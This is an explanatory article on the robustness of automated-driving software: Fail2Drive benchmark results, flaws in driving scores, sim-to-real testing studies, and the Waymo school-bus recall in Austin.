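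Pairing matters because some routes are harder than others. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of familiar routes and 55% of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar routes also had sharper bends and denser traffic, nobody could tell whether the unfamiliarity, the bends or the traffic caused the 25-point drop. In a paired test, the bends and traffic settings stay the same, so the change being tested is the likely cause of any consistent loss.

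The benchmark reports three scores. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. If a car finishes the route but has one collision with a factor of 0.6, it scores 60. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time with no infraction at all, so the same drive counts as a failure. The third score combines the driving score *D* and the success rate *S* in their harmonic mean:

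combined score = 2*DS* / (*D* + *S*)

The harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate lies closer to the lower of the two. On the new routes, a model called SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives a harmonic mean of 2 × 71.7 × 55.0 / (71.7 + 55.0), or 62.2.

CARLA does not reproduce a run exactly, even with the same random seed. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one scenario five times with identical settings and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. A single pair of runs therefore proves little, and Gerstenecker and colleagues averaged three runs of each model on every route.

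### A fifth of the successes disappear

The researchers tested seven learned models and one driver with hand-written rules. Lidar, in the table, is a laser scanner that measures distances.

| Driver | Main input | Success, familiar routes | Success, new routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
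| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rate of the learned models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, so a model that had succeeded on 100 routes would now succeed on about 77. The average loss was 15.0 percentage points. Driving scores fell much less, by 8.6% on average, because a car that hits something and carries on keeps part of its score.

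A model with a small relative fall can still perform poorly. Orion lost the least, but it failed on almost half of the familiar routes. Scores on the familiar routes also poorly predicted how the better models would rank on the new ones. SimLingo beat HiP-AD by almost nine points on the familiar routes but scored slightly lower on the new ones. Of the learned models, PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate before the change, and TransFuser++ had the highest afterwards.

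However, small differences between models mean little. If the 100 new routes are a sample of all the situations one might have chosen, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The gap between PlanT's 58.0% and TransFuser++'s 61.1% is smaller than that.

### What kind of change does the damage

Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. How much their performance dropped depended heavily on the kind of change.

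| Category | Example | Right response | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractions | Construction site beside the road | Drive on | −4.4% |
| Unfamiliar reasons to slow down | A deer crosses the road | Brake | −7.2% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles to avoid | Construction site without its warning sign | Go around | −33.6% |
| New behaviour | Trucks block the whole road | Stop and wait | −53.6% |

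The first two rows are fairly encouraging. Most of the models ignored harmless objects and braked for many things they had never seen. Some of the recorded failures were mild. When stop signs had snow or stickers on them, SimLingo's stopping infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, but it still recognised the signs. CARLA penalised it for stopping too far from the line.

The failures to go around an obstacle are harder to excuse. With unfamiliar objects in the lane, the combined scores ranged from 11.4 for HiP-AD to 22.8 for TransFuser++, although the objects were large and clearly visible. TransFuser++ had a combined score of 33.2 on CARLA's standard construction sites and 0 once the researchers removed the main warning sign, even though the road was just as blocked and the car needed the same manoeuvre.

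New behaviour produced the largest losses. On fully blocked roads, TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. SimLingo collided in 87% of cases when pedestrians walked along the lane, and its text descriptions of its own driving often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

The 53.6% cannot be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, even though the routes are paired. In three of the four behaviour classes, the familiar route is the same road with nothing in the way, so the new route is harder as well as less familiar. The construction site without its sign is a cleaner test of unfamiliarity, because the car has to go around the site in both versions.

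In one scenario, a wall blocks the road. On four of the five routes, the wall carries a full-size picture of a road, and on the fifth it is plain brick. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the wall disappears. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to 0. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the picture and correctly identified a vehicle in it. But the picture cannot fully explain the failures, because a score of 0 across all five routes means that the models also failed at the brick wall, and TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it.

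### PlanT could not blame its eyesight

PlanT 2.0 gets the true positions of the objects around it from the simulator instead of using cameras, so it only has to decide how to drive. It still had the largest relative loss of the seven models, so poor vision cannot be the general explanation for the losses.

PlanT's mistakes point to the shortcut learning described earlier. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0. When they put a mailbox on the centre line, clear of PlanT's lane, it swerved as if it had reached a construction site. In both cases PlanT had the objects' positions but had learned the wrong rule about them.

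Better vision would still help other models. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose upright legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. TransFuser++ also missed obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data.

### The expert had help

The rule-based expert barely lost anything, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios. Its result of 95.3% shows that almost all of the new routes are solvable, so the learned models were not failing at impossible tasks. The result does not show whether hand-written rules generalise better than learned ones, because that would require testing the expert in situations its programmers did not foresee.

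In a small test, Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine at the edge of a lane, always leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The *Fail2Drive* expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. TransFuser++ hit it only three times, mostly because it stopped, and HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, two newer models that had learned from the expert's driving, hit it every time.

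### Newer models score higher, but most still have a gap

Since April 2026, several groups have reported results on *Fail2Drive*. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the simplest addition, giving SimLingo a small switch that decides, for each camera frame, whether to reason in words before acting. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) trains SimLingo further on situations that its own driving led to. *AutoAgent0* (2026) leaves the driving model unchanged and adds a checker that can reject its plans.

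| Driver | Success, familiar routes | Success, new routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (original) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| SimLingo with RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% | 17.5% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10.5% |

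BridgeDrive is much better than the original seven on both kinds of route, but its relative fall is close to their average. Its driving score on Bench2Drive is 96.3, against 97.0 for the rule-based expert. On the new Fail2Drive routes it trails the expert by 12 points, a gap that a developer who looked only at Bench2Drive would miss.

BLUE raised SimLingo's success by about the same amount on familiar and new routes, so the model drove better but was not much less dependent on familiar scenes. RoG-DAgger barely changed success on familiar routes but raised it by 11 points on new ones. In this version of DAgger, the expert's training examples also cover the two seconds before a collision or other infraction, so the model can learn to prevent trouble as well as recover from it. Afterwards, it slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, a scenario missing from its additional training. Zhong and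 colleagues also replaced SimLingo's underlying language model. They report that this made little difference in preliminary tests, but it means the comparison with the original does not perfectly isolate the effect of RoG-DAgger.

The largest gains came from checking plans before the car carried them out. In AutoAgent0, separate detectors describe the scene, and fixed rules reject paths that look unsafe. If none of the driving model's proposals passes, a general vision-language model picks another manoeuvre, such as creeping forward or reversing, which the same rules check. With a weaker driving model, SparseDriveV2, these checks and fallback manoeuvres raised success on the new routes from 52.7% to 81.0%.

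These numbers warrant some caution because AutoAgent0's developers added specially trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles and used some of the benchmark's routes for calibration. On the 80 pairs kept out of calibration, SparseDriveV2 with the checker still succeeded on 85.0% of the new routes, in one run per route. Speed is a bigger problem, because choosing a recovery manoeuvre takes seconds and a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres each second.

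Two of AutoAgent0's comparisons help to explain where the gain comes from. A simpler monitor, which only braked when the car came too close to something, lowered SparseDriveV2's average success from 63.8% to 55.6%, because cars that only stop often fail to finish. When the developers replaced AutoAgent0's detectors with the simulator's record of the scene, average success rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. Better perception therefore helped a system with explicit rules for using it, whereas PlanT misused the true positions it was given.

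*Fail2Drive* may become less informative as more groups use it. Its rules forbid training on the new scenarios, but developers who use its scores to choose between versions of a model will gradually fit their software to those scenarios.

### A high score can hide a bad decision

Bulat and colleagues found another weakness in the driving score, which can be higher for a model that hits an obstacle than for one that stops. They parked two cars at the sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them step by step until it closed. At the four narrowest settings, a car should stop. TransFuser++ and TFv6 did so in all 12 of their runs and scored 40.6 and 39.1 on average. SimLingo never stopped and made contact every time, but scored 52.2 because it got further along the route. BridgeDrive also made contact every time without stopping, but scored 36.1.

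*Fail2Drive*'s blocked roads largely avoid this problem, because the obstacle disappears after a minute and a car that waited can finish. Still, BridgeDrive has the highest success rate on the new routes among the models listed here that have no checker, and it never stopped for a gap that was too narrow. A model with a 75% success rate can therefore still fail completely in a situation that the benchmark doesn't contain.

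Small errors also have little time to compound on short routes. Zhong and colleagues report that SimLingo's driving score is 85 on Bench2Drive but only 22 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long. Part of this drop comes from how the score is calculated, because each additional infraction multiplies it down and Longest6 v2 also penalises slow driving. The standard expert's score also fell, from 97 to 73.

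All of these models are research software, and none is used in a commercial robotaxi. Their parameters are frozen during the test, so the results do not show how learning during use would improve or worsen their driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues call robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. "Necessary" seems too strong, since software trained on real images could fail in CARLA only because the graphics are unfamiliar.

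### Moving to a different city

Results from other simulators suggest that the problem is not limited to CARLA, although few of them isolate its cause as clearly. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tested two versions of the driving model Alpamayo on rare events, such as work zones, in the simulator AlpaSim, and they collided in 58.8% and 61.1% of cases. Without matching runs in ordinary situations, it is unclear how much the rarity of the events contributed to these rates.

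*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does include a baseline on familiar scenarios. The team took planners trained on recorded traffic from North America and Singapore and tested them on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. The new scenarios come from drone recordings and contain many more pedestrians and cyclists. Like PlanT, the planners receive object positions instead of camera images. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

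| Driver | How it was developed | Familiar cities | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | – | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 89.9 | 37.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation learning plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation learning | 84.3 | 34.0 |

In the familiar cities, four of the five planners scored within about four points of each other. In the new ones, CaRL scored 35 points higher than Diffusion Planner. PDM-Closed, whose rules nobody had extended for these cities, lost almost half its score. It caused no more collisions than CaRL but covered only about half the distance the human drivers did. This is further evidence that the *Fail2Drive* expert's result doesn't show a general advantage of rules.

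Scores fall further than in *Fail2Drive*, but road layout, crowding and local driving habits all changed at once. Some of the loss also comes from the simulation, because the other road users in these runs follow their recorded paths and do not react to the planner. When Canevaro and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles react, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0, while CaRL still led with 70.3. However, CaRL is only one example of reinforcement learning, and its training rewards resembled the benchmark's scoring.

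In a second test, Canevaro and colleagues kept the familiar cities and disturbed the car's steering and acceleration with errors that lasted about half a second. At the highest setting, Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.9 to 52.9, and in one example it drifted out of its lane into oncoming traffic. CaRL's score fell from 93.9 to 87.1. Canevaro and colleagues think CaRL lost less because reinforcement learning had put it in many awkward positions during training, and it had to recover from them on its own.

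## Do results from simulation carry over to a real vehicle?

The driving models in *Fail2Drive* were tested only in simulation. A company that wants to put a car on the road needs to know whether it would pass and fail the same tests there. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways in which the gap between simulated and real tests can mislead. False confidence arises when the simulator is more benign than the road, so a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, where someone can get hurt. A false alarm is a simulated failure that the real car would not repeat, and it wastes engineers' time.

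### Which parts of a test are real

The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data, such as the lack of glare and noise in simulated images. The actuation gap is the difference in how the simulated and real cars respond to the same steering, throttle and brake commands. Both contribute to the behaviour gap, which is the difference in how the software drives in simulation and in a real car.

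A small difference between simulation and reality can affect a car's behaviour more than a large one. The network may still steer correctly when the perception gap is so large that simulated images look nothing like a real street, but a tiny timing error can turn a pass into a collision if the car was already braking at the last moment.

Engineers can close parts of the gap by replacing simulated components with real ones.

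| Kind of test | What the software sees | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | A simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | A real car |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with virtual objects added | A real car |
| Real-world | Real sensor data | A real car |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car might drive across an empty yard while a tracking system reports its position to the simulator. The simulator produces the images a camera would record at that position in a virtual street. In a mixed-reality test, the car's own camera films the yard and the simulator only draws a pedestrian into the picture, so the car can hit the pedestrian without hurting anyone. Researchers use these labels loosely, so it helps to check which components were real in each study.

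### A model car in two rooms

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared all four kinds of test. They used a Donkey Car, an open-source model car, with a camera and a depth sensor with a five-metre range. They also built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and the tracks it drove on.

The tests used two driving systems, one at a time. The end-to-end system was a network trained on 50 laps of real driving in the first room to steer from camera images. The modular system used a fixed procedure to find obstacles in the depth data, then planned a path around them and followed it. Neither system changed during the tests.

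The track in the first room measured four by four metres. In the easy layout, both obstacles stood on straights in plain view. In the hard layout, one stood in a bend and the other just after it. The second room had a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background, none of which were in the camera network's training data. A run counted as a failure if the car left its lane or hit an obstacle.

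| System and track | Real-world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
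| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

A tester who ran only the easy layout would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. On the hard layout, the end-to-end system left the track in every simulated run but in no real one. The simulator also made the modular system look safer than it was, since the real car left its lane twice and hit obstacles twice.

The second room is most relevant to the worry about similar surroundings. The end-to-end system failed every real run there but completed every simulated one. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's static visuals did not expose the network to the unfamiliar background. The simulator underestimated this network's performance in the first room and overestimated it in the second, so no fixed correction to its results would have worked. The modular system coped with the new room, probably because the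 background hardly affects depth measurements.

Equal failure counts alone would not show that failures transfer, since the car might fail in different places. In mixed reality, the modular system hit obstacles at the same location as in the real runs, and its lane departures differed only slightly in timing and position. The vehicle-in-the-loop failures matched the real ones less closely, as the car hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different part of the track.

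These are small numbers. If the modular system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, four failures in 16 runs would all occur in simulation or all in reality about 8% of the time. The corresponding probability is 10% for the three runs in the second room and below 1% for the end-to-end system on the hard layout.

### Why the images mattered more than the wheels

On the hard layout, the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests used the same physical car and the same end-to-end network. The network failed all five runs with simulated images and none with mostly real ones, so the difference in results must have come from the images.

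A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer had to detect them. It then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The simulated and real paths also moved closer together, with the Fréchet distance between them falling from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This distance is often explained as the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

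The actuation gap was substantial, though. In left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m, but in right turns it was only 0.16 m smaller. Its braking distance was about 2 cm shorter than the real car's 18 cm. The throttle results are harder to interpret. Given the same commands for three seconds, the simulated car reportedly travelled 0.87 m farther than the real one at an average speed 0.43 m/s lower, which cannot both be true of the same run.

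Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed most of these errors, as one would expect when the same physical car moves in both tests, but the car now stopped about 5 cm too late.

A car that learns in use could also adapt to errors in the simulated dynamics. If it tuned its steering in this simulator, it would learn to compensate for left turns that were much too tight, and that correction would be wrong on the real track. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test such a car.

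On structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two images are identical, fully simulated camera images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Some of this advantage arises because a mixed-reality image keeps the real background and changes only the added objects. The mean error in the depth data fell from about 11 cm to 4 cm with mixed reality. But mixed reality had weaknesses at longer range. When two obstacles were 1.6 m away, the virtual ones overlapped poorly with the real ones in the image.

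### From a model car to a full-size one

The model car drove at about 0.6 m/s, slower than walking pace, so little can be learned from its tests about sliding tyres or weight shifting under hard braking. A 12% error in braking distance is 2 cm for the model, but nearly 3 m for a car that needs 23 m to stop from 72 km/h. The simulator's graphics were also not fully photorealistic. The low speed and the graphics both make perception look more important relative to actuation than it might be for a full-size car in a better simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that their set-up may have amplified the gap, and they expect similar problems in full-size vehicles, but to a different degree.

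*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation with real tests of a full-size Lincoln MKZ. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a test site in California and in a digital twin of that site. It had to turn right while a pedestrian started to cross the road, hesitated and walked on. At the real test site, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road.

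The researchers simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. They called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulations. They then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on the track.

| Result in simulation | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
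|---|---|---|
| Safe (5 versions) | 14 runs | 1 run |
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 3 runs | 5 runs, including a collision |

The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases, which would otherwise have been rare. How often it wrongly predicted that a run would be safe is less certain. One unsafe run in 15 is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 32%, even if we treat repeated runs of the same version as independent. In the unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, centre to centre, but the simulation had predicted 5.85 m. Two other runs of the same version were close to the prediction, at 5.73 m and 6.36 m.

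Some of this variation came from the track rather than the simulator. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the timing was never exact. To remove that difference, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the timings from the track. The simulated paths still differed more from the real path than from one another. One simulated car turned too sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well.

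The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, in which Apollo kept switching between yielding and going ahead. They attributed another to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk, and the collision to a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This does not contradict the model-car study, because a car's failures can have different causes from the gap between simulation and reality.

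Full-size vehicles are more common in this research than the model-car study might suggest. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76 used one, nine used small vehicles or robots, and 91 reported no hardware. But a study can use a real car without checking whether it fails the same tests as in simulation. Only 34 studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only three measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Researchers can therefore seldom trace a flaw in a simulated image through to a changed test result.

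The survey covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out most of what companies do internally. It counts what researchers measured, so its totals cannot show how often simulation results differ from real-world results.

### Good predictions, bad driving

Many studies in this field use recorded drives, which contain real sensor data and cost little to reuse but allow only open-loop tests. As early as 2019, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues measured what such tests miss. Their paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) tests of steering networks from a public competition held by Udacity, an online education company.

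In offline (open-loop) testing, each network predicted a steering angle for every image in a fixed sequence, and the researchers measured its error. In online (closed-loop) testing, the network steered a car in a commercial simulator, and straying 1.5 m or more from the lane centre counted as a safety violation. Every large offline error corresponded to a severe violation online, but many violations occurred without any large prediction error.

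Small errors are enough because they accumulate. A car that heads half a degree too far left at 20 m/s drifts 17 cm sideways every second, so it exceeds the 1.5 m limit in under nine seconds. An error this small would hardly show in the average prediction error.

Ul Haq and colleagues also found that simulated images produced prediction errors similar to those on real recordings, and concluded that simulated images could replace real ones for this purpose. But similar average errors do not establish similar driving, because so many violations did not show up in the average error. The online tests also used a simulator, so the study compares two kinds of test without showing how either relates to a real road.

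Newer work has mostly confirmed the problem and found better offline measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for models with both offline and closed-loop scores. For seven models, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score in CARLA, but the values it lists give only about −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

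A score from the offline benchmark NAVSIM predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The score combines checks for collisions and for leaving the road with measures of safety margin, comfort and progress. Progress alone predicted the closed-loop ranking better than the collision check did (0.83 against 0.45), partly because the models hardly differed in collisions. One very cautious model, SafeDrive, came third offline but fifth in closed-loop driving, where slow driving lowers the score. Eight models from different papers are weak evidence for these findings, and the driving scores again come from a simulator.

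*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests giving more weight to errors made when the model is uncertain. This raised the measure's correlation with closed-loop driving by 13% in CARLA, and the researchers also tested the measure on a small real vehicle.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes three steering models for the driver-assistance system openpilot. The model trained only on recordings had the lowest error on recorded data (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394) but failed the closed-loop tests in simulation. The other two were trained in simulators built from real driving data, and 500 users then drove with them on public roads over about two months. Their use in real cars shows that skills learned in simulation can transfer, at least with a human supervising, but not whether the models fail in the same ways in simulation and on the road.

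### What testers in industry say

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each from a different company. The interviewees worked in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium, mostly for large vehicle manufacturers. Their roles ranged from system tester to managing director, and they had two to 12 years of experience in the field.

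The study found that evidence from simulation and development does not always transfer reliably to deployed vehicles. Interviewees mentioned differences in sensor behaviour, materials and reflections, as well as objects that simplified scenes leave out. Perception was especially hard to test because reproducing lighting and shadows takes a lot of resources.

One senior engineer described another problem, which even a perfect simulation of the road would not solve. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the smaller computer in the car. They may store its parameters with fewer digits (quantisation), remove some of its connections (pruning) or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). The converted network can respond differently or more slowly. In the notation used earlier, the team tested *f*(*x*; *θ*) but the car runs a slightly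 different function. Freezing the software after conversion does not remove this difference. Interviewees recommended repeating the simulated tests after conversion.

The study cannot show how common or how large these problems are. Seven of the nine participants were existing contacts of Song and colleagues, who relied on the participants' descriptions and did not inspect test records. Still, the study adds to the 2017 interviews by Knauss and colleagues, whose participants were mostly looking ahead to systems that did not yet exist.

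### Showing that a simulator is good enough for one purpose

The same interviewees thought that how closely a simulator must match reality depends on its purpose. A simulator that passes object positions straight to the planner may be good enough for testing lane changes, but it cannot test whether the car detects a cyclist at dusk. Lambertenghi and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey and ask researchers to state which decision a simulation supports, under what conditions, and how much disagreement with reality is acceptable. They report that UN guidelines for virtual testing also recommend comparisons with physical tests.

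The simplest method is to run the same cases in simulation and on a track and count the disagreements, as in the table for the Lincoln. Its main limit is the number of track runs it needs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would fail on the track, a tester needs about 300 independent track runs of cases that passed in simulation, with no failures. Fremont and colleagues completed around 25 runs in half a day, after eight people spent the other half setting up. At that rate, 300 runs would take 12 days for one pedestrian at one junction.

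A second method relies on a known limit to how far the real car strays from its simulated path. If the car passes in simulation with a safety margin larger than that limit, it should also pass in reality. Fremont and colleagues calculated the limit by combining differences in position and timing, and got between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. Guaranteeing a gap of 2.5 m on the track would require a simulated gap of at least 7.5 m. None of their seven versions had a simulated gap above 6 m, and they concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough for guarantees.

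Other methods accept that the simulator is wrong and correct for it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, estimate an average for real driving, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. They begin with real drives that they have also simulated, and add many drives that they have only simulated:

estimate = *R* − *β* × (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

*R* is the average over the real drives, *S*₁ the average over simulations of those same drives, and *S*₂ the average over the additional simulations. The factor *β* depends on how closely the simulated and real results vary together. Suppose the real drives average 10 m, their simulations 9 m and the additional simulations 8.5 m. With *β* = 1, the estimate is 10 − (9 − 8.5) = 9.5 m. It is lower than the real average because the real drives were apparently slightly easier than usual. If the simulator always reads a metre too low, the estimate does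 not change, because the error cancels out when *S*₂ is subtracted from *S*₁.

The team, mostly from the chip company NVIDIA, tried this with 138 real drives through intersections and 781 additional simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995. The variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%, a precision that would have taken 807 real drives to match without simulation. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations contributed almost nothing, which is a useful safeguard against relying on a poor simulator.

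The simulator in the driving experiment reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, and the same driving software produced both the simulated and the real results. A new release might drive differently, and the simulator would have to show views and reactions that nobody recorded, so the correlation would need checking again. The method also estimates averages and assumes that the drives are a random sample of normal driving. A simulator can predict the average distance to other cars almost perfectly and still fail to predict a rare crash.

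## What happens when automated vehicles meet new conditions on public roads?

On public roads, a tested system encounters conditions that its developers did not foresee or thought they had covered. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and its remedy. For robotaxis, the remedy may be new software or a ban on driving in certain places, neither of which requires taking the cars to a garage.

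The best-documented recent cases involve Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so these cases are not evidence that other operators do better. Because the software does not change between releases, a fault stays in every car until the company installs a new version or restricts where the cars drive.

### School buses in Austin

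Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past while the lights were flashing.

Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes treated its own car, while waiting for a school bus, as an obstruction to the bus. The car drove on to clear the way while the bus's stop signals were still on.

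Moving out of a bus's way is sensible when the bus is trying to pull out, and better prediction is normally an improvement, but the combination caused the fault. Baldini's proposal to re-test unchanged functions before each update is aimed at faults like this. The fault may also have been harder to notice because Austin's school year began on 19 August, so a release tested on public roads over the summer would have encountered few school buses.

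The first case Waymo traced to the fault came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The school district, Austin ISD, lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in its letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least seven of the 19 are missing from Waymo's 12. Some may not have led to a citation in time, but others may have had a different cause. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director, Kris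 Hafezizadeh, reports that some cars did not stop at all, which differs somewhat from the behaviour the recall describes.

### After the fix

The district also complains in its letter that five passes came after Waymo gave assurances on 5 November that the new software was in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 passes to 14 November, three days before the installation was complete.

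Later cases are harder to explain away. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a school bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Early that month, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Nobody has published the results, so the cars may not have passed the tests before failing on the road. Still, testing with real cars, real buses and the district's full cooperation did not end the violations.

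One of the later passes had a quite different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. The car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

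The September and January failures had different causes, though they look the same on video. In September the software misjudged its own position relative to the bus, and in January it followed a wrong answer from a person. Retraining the prediction model would not fix the January failure.

By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations. The rate had fallen, from 19 in the first 12 or 13 weeks to five in the next nine, though the second period included the winter holidays. Pickford, an Austin school police official, compared the cars unfavorably with human drivers, who tend not to reoffend after a ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). That is literally true of each car between releases. A ticket can change one human driver's habits within a day. A Waymo release takes longer, but it can improve the whole fleet's driving or, as in August, make it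 worse.

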